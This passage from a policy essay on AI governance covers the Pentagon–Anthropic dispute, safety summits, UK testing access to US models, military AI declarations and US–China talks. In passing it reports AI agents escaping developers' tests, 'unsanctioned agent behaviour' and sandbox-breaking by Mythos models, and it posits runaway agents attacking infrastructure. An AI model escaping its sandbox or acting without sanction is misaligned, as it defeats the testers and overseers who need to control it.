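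In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, "human involvement" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person activates a swarm of drones and then leaves it unsupervised. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't address Anthropic's concern about the lawful combining of data. If the department had been certain it would never want AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, it could easily have accepted both limits, unless it feared that other suppliers would ask for their own. Hegseth's general rule suggests that it did fear this, but he may also have wanted to keep those uses available.

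The case leaves some of the most important questions unanswered. No court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, because the judges were reviewing how the government treated a supplier. The case also doesn't show what would have happened if the Pentagon had no good substitute for Claude. Hegseth might have used the Defense Production Act, which would have tested the state's power to compel a developer much more directly. The personal hostility between this administration and Anthropic may also have made the punishment harsher than another company would face. The restrictions that other developers ask for in their next contracts will make it easier to judge whether the punishment has frightened them.

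## The record of agreements across borders

A contract can limit what one company's model does for one army, but governments that want to limit foreign armies and developers have to negotiate with each other. Since 2023 they have signed many agreements on AI, nearly all of them voluntary. Diplomats have mostly kept military AI out of the general agreements and discussed it separately.

### Summits from Bletchley to Delhi

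In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

The scientific work that followed went well. The governments at Bletchley backed an independent report on frontier AI. According to DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, the UK commissioned the report and the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, hosted its secretariat. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues updated in 2026.

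The testing promise had a worse start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs thought this broke the Bletchley agreement and wanted the government to name the companies.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. No other summit has come as close to setting a real limit. But each company sets its own threshold and can change it, as OpenAI has reserved the right to do.

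The emphasis on safety weakened at the Paris summit in February 2025, which *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes as mainly about economic opportunity. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The Group of Seven rich democracies (G7) had produced a code of conduct in 2023 that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves, but their 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety".

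India held the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on spreading AI's benefits. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its voluntary declaration. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, said that his government rejected global governance of AI. The US government was evidently willing to sign again once a declaration contained few demands that it disliked.

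Trump can't be the only cause of this, since Kraus points out that France changed its mind before his election. France had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, and one of Mistral's co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company. A government's support for common rules seems to depend partly on whether its own companies would have to follow them.

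Kraus wrote in August 2025, before AI agents began escaping from their developers' tests. Since then the American position has softened a little. On October 9, 2026, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The United Nations, and a new call from Paris

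The United Nations has moved more slowly but includes nearly every country. In 2024 the General Assembly passed its first major resolution on AI, which the United States introduced and all 193 members supported. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

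The panel's work overlaps considerably with that of Bengio and colleagues, but countries with no AI industry helped choose the panel's members and may therefore trust it more. However, the panel was slow to form, as governments promised it in September 2024 and took about 17 months to appoint its members.

Given this record, the UN's latest goal looks very ambitious. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He has some support from industry. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council about increasingly powerful AI and urged governments to manage it together, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.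 LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make it the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, but Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

Smaller groups can reach agreements faster. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

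| Text | Notable absentees | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None of the leading AI powers | To work together on frontier risks |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | China | Government tests before release |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that chose not to sign | Published risk limits, set by each company |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | China | To protect human rights and democracy when using AI |
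| Paris statement, 2025 | United States, Britain | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary work on wider access to AI |
| Paris Call, 2026 | United States, China, Google, Meta | Incident alerts, and outside testing "where appropriate" |

Only the Council of Europe's treaty is legally binding, but it lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. The Biden administration, which signed the treaty, had also sought exemptions for private companies.

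### What the national institutes share

Government institutes have turned some of these promises into routine work. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share research and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute. That autumn the United States announced an international network of institutes, whose members also included Australia, France and the EU. Kraus sees a retreat from safety here too, since the two founding institutes changed their names in 2025. The network dropped "safety" from its own name at the end of that year.

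Cooperation on methods continued anyway. Institutes in several countries and independent evaluators in the United States use Inspect, a free British tool for testing models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Sharing such a tool reveals how a country tests models but nothing about the models themselves. The AI Security Institute describes a similar British–Australian agreement of May 2026 as covering good practice in evaluation and the exchange of research findings.

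Access to models is harder to share because American companies own the most capable ones. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Star reports that UK AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million for the year. The British figure may cover several years, but UK AISI is still the best-funded government tester in the world, and Britain cannot order the leading developers to give it access to their models.

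### The White House asks the companies to wait

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on September 1, 2026. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI hadn't been able to test it before release, although comparable American organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Publicly, the government pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

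Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his staff had no access to Mythos 5.1. He said they could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On September 24, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber defence. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason a senior official gave Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg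 the next day.

The timing was awkward for Burnham. He had met Trump on September 22 and spent the week in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" in AI, with UK AISI in a leading role, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

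Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. UK AISI's difficulty with Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier, because Anthropic had released the model 40 days before the Telegraph's story. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Access has therefore returned in practice, but it still depends on goodwill. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked how long it would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

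### Why Washington wanted to go first

American officials said they wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. That is sensible, because if American agencies examine the models first, they can begin repairs before anyone else with access finds the same flaws. Each extra organisation is also another place where a spy might get hold of the model or the test results. Trump's Executive Order 14409 had already set out a similar head start for models with strong cyber capabilities.

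The aim justifies a head start but doesn't explain why the British had to wait until after the launch. Mythos 5.1 went to private American organisations on September 1. That fits the aim, since companies run much of the country's infrastructure, but it weakens the argument about theft. It's hard to believe that a British government team with years of experience testing such models was a greater risk than all those companies.

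The claim that this had always been the policy is also difficult to judge. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI had examined both Mythos and Fable before their release. American agencies may well have tested both models first and still left the British some time before release. If so, Washington could have kept testing first without shutting allies out.

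### What allied testers lose

Britain loses time to defend itself if a new AI model reaches its defenders late. Its hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. During a delay, an attacker might find such vulnerabilities first.

American users also lose the benefit of UK AISI's pre-release tests, which have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. When UK AISI finds a weak safeguard, the developer can fix it for customers everywhere. Developers also get a second opinion from testers who don't answer to the US government.

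A tester that can lose access may also become more careful about what it publishes. ITPro mentions that UK AISI had recently described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nobody has produced evidence linking this to the exclusion, and Anthropic had admitted to similar problems. But the next time the institute has an embarrassing finding about an American model, its staff will know that they can lose access.

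Most other countries have more to worry about than Britain, because they never had this access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a response by the British defence think tank RUSI to the American export controls of June 2026, warns that treating access as a matter of national security pushes allies towards building their own models or using Chinese ones that anyone can download. That month a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, said it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore already bases its national programme on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American official who cares mainly about the lead over China should count this as a drawback of restricting access.

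The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, and both the power and its conditions are public. RUSI prefers this to a secret American threshold, but it concedes that developers are reluctant to open up to a body that also regulates them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, after the newer Mythos 5.1 had come out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Act covers models offered in the EU, so it would probably be of little use for a model offered only to Americans. Britain got earlier and fuller access through voluntary requests, until the White House asked for something else.

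RUSI says that tests before release are limited, because the laboratories themselves admit that many of them are harmless stand-ins for real tasks and that results vary with the tools around the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access to models. It could help to set standards for companies that test AI, and study ways to verify agreements or trace what AI agents do. They think it could be an honest broker in this work because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This is good advice, but verification research needs capable models to practise on, so the institute can't go long without access to frontier models.

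### Promises about military AI

The fullest text on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia has. Endorsers say they will review the legality of AI weapons, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but nobody checks whether they do. The declaration is not legally binding, so if the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waived a test that it calls for, the United States would be breaking aRpromise without violating any law.

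The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Both backed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

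Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a text. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for more discussion, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but the resolution is not binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The United States and Russia have preferred to rely on the existing laws of war, and states also disagree about how much human control a lawful weapon needs. The Pentagon and Anthropic had the same kind of disagreement over the phrase "human involvement".

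At their 2025 summit, NATO members published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. Kraus quotes its statement that some procurement and procedural risks must be "an inherent part" of rapid adoption.

The best-known success is a one-sentence commitment from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the 2023 American declaration had included a similar commitment, but the final version left it out. The idea therefore did better as a separate promise between two rivals than as part of a long text for dozens of countries.

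The promise doesn't provide for inspections or define control, so a president could formally make the decision while relying entirely on an AI system's account of an incoming attack. Both countries probably meant to keep humans in charge anyway, so the promise may have changed little except what each expects of the other. That change is still useful, because a government that thinks its rival has automated its nuclear forces has a reason to do the same.

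### American–Chinese talks in late 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump uses the term for all AI, so an agreement about "super intelligence" need not concern the systems that safety researchers mean by it.

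On November 10 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described three plans for the talks: exchanges on how to evaluate models before release, ways to preserve human control, and the channel for serious incidents. He didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told an interviewer afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

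Bessent's version covers all military decisions, so it goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. It is also far more specific than the words Xinhua attributed to Xi, and a minister's summary in an interview is weak evidence of what two governments accepted. The qualification about "major" actions is also open to wide interpretation, and a drone that chooses its own target might not count as one.

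The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States and China promised more cooperation on AI at their meeting but announced no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on technology for China, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump could approve the talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, a lead can make a government more willing to talk, which supports the agencies' view of what a lead is for. But the trailing side may see the same talks as a way to keep it behind.

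### Whether a hotline could stop a mistaken war

The incident channel is the most practical result of these meetings. The researcher Christopher LaRoche called it a possible "step in the right direction" and noted that either government would find it hard to show that an AI agent's intrusion was an accident. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games wanted such a channel in place before a crisis. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

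A harder problem is that a government behind an attack would also pick up the phone and deny it. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack came from runaway AI agents and a 50 per cent chance that it came from Beijing. A bare denial leaves the odds where they were, because they would hear it in both cases. Now suppose the Chinese side sends technical logs. An innocent government could produce convincing ones 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20 per cent of the time. When convincing logs arrive, the chance that the attack was an accident rises to

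0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

In the earlier calculation about a cyberattack with no known author, an official who thought misplaced trust three times as harmful as a mistaken confrontation would cooperate only if more than 75 per cent confident that trust was warranted. This official would cooperate after seeing the logs, but not after the denial alone. The numbers are invented, but the hotline's value depends on what each side is willing to send through it. Detailed logs might reveal how a laboratory runs its agents and where its defences failed, so the two governments could agree in advance on a short list of records that would show whether a denial is true without revealing much else.

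### What the successes have in common

The agreements that lasted tend to be about a narrow subject in which both sides have an interest, and to require little disclosure:

| Agreement or talks | What each side must reveal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Almost nothing, since it reviews existing evidence | Regular reports with wide support |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nothing | The promise stands, but nobody can check it |
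| American–Chinese incident channel, 2026 | Little to set up; possibly a lot in a crisis | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| British tests of American models | A great deal, mostly by the companies | Useful results, with an interruption in 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Depends on how countries would check a ban | More than ten years of discussion |

Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts this pattern, because the disclosure an agreement requires often endangers the state that discloses. British testing is the exception. For about two years, trust allowed far more disclosure than any rival would accept, and the testing gave developers findings they could act on. It was interrupted as soon as Washington began to treat access to the models as a national asset.

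The other cases may not be successes. Governments can easily sign agreements that reveal nothing and cover only shared interests, because these require so little of them. The three features therefore do much more to explain why governments sign agreements than whether those agreements change anything. An agreement to do what both sides already intended could last for decades without preventing any accidents.

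### Habits of cooperation, or a substitute for limits

Defenders of weak agreements answer that such agreements are a beginning. The Bletchley Declaration bound nobody, but it led to a shared scientific report and to government testing that found flaws. The 2024 nuclear statement may have made it easier for Trump and Xi to talk about human control of other weapons. Officials who meet regularly learn what the other side means by words such as "safety". Governments that already have contacts and definitions can act faster when an accident makes them willing to accept stronger commitments.

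Critics think the texts take up attention that might have gone into making laws. A leader can sign one and take credit, and nobody can show later that the country broke its word. Promises can also lapse with little notice. An accord that AI companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it. The companies that refused to show models to Britain's institute after Bletchley faced no penalty.

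One way to tell whether agreements are building a habit of cooperation or substituting for it is to check whether each new text contains stronger commitments than the one before. The large summits mostly fail this test. Bletchley produced a plan for testing and Seoul a promise to stop at a stated limit, but the commitments from Paris and Delhi were weaker, and the Paris Call lets its signatories decide when outside testing is appropriate. The American–Chinese talks pass so far, even though the two governments trust each other very little. They have moved from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a channel, a dialogue and perhaps a broader military promise.

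The difference may be that the summits try to cover everything for everybody, while the two rivals have picked a few dangers they both fear. But the critics are right that neither kind of agreement has yet stopped a developer from training or releasing a model. When governments have held models back, they have used national power, as Washington did with export controls in June and its request to the companies in September.
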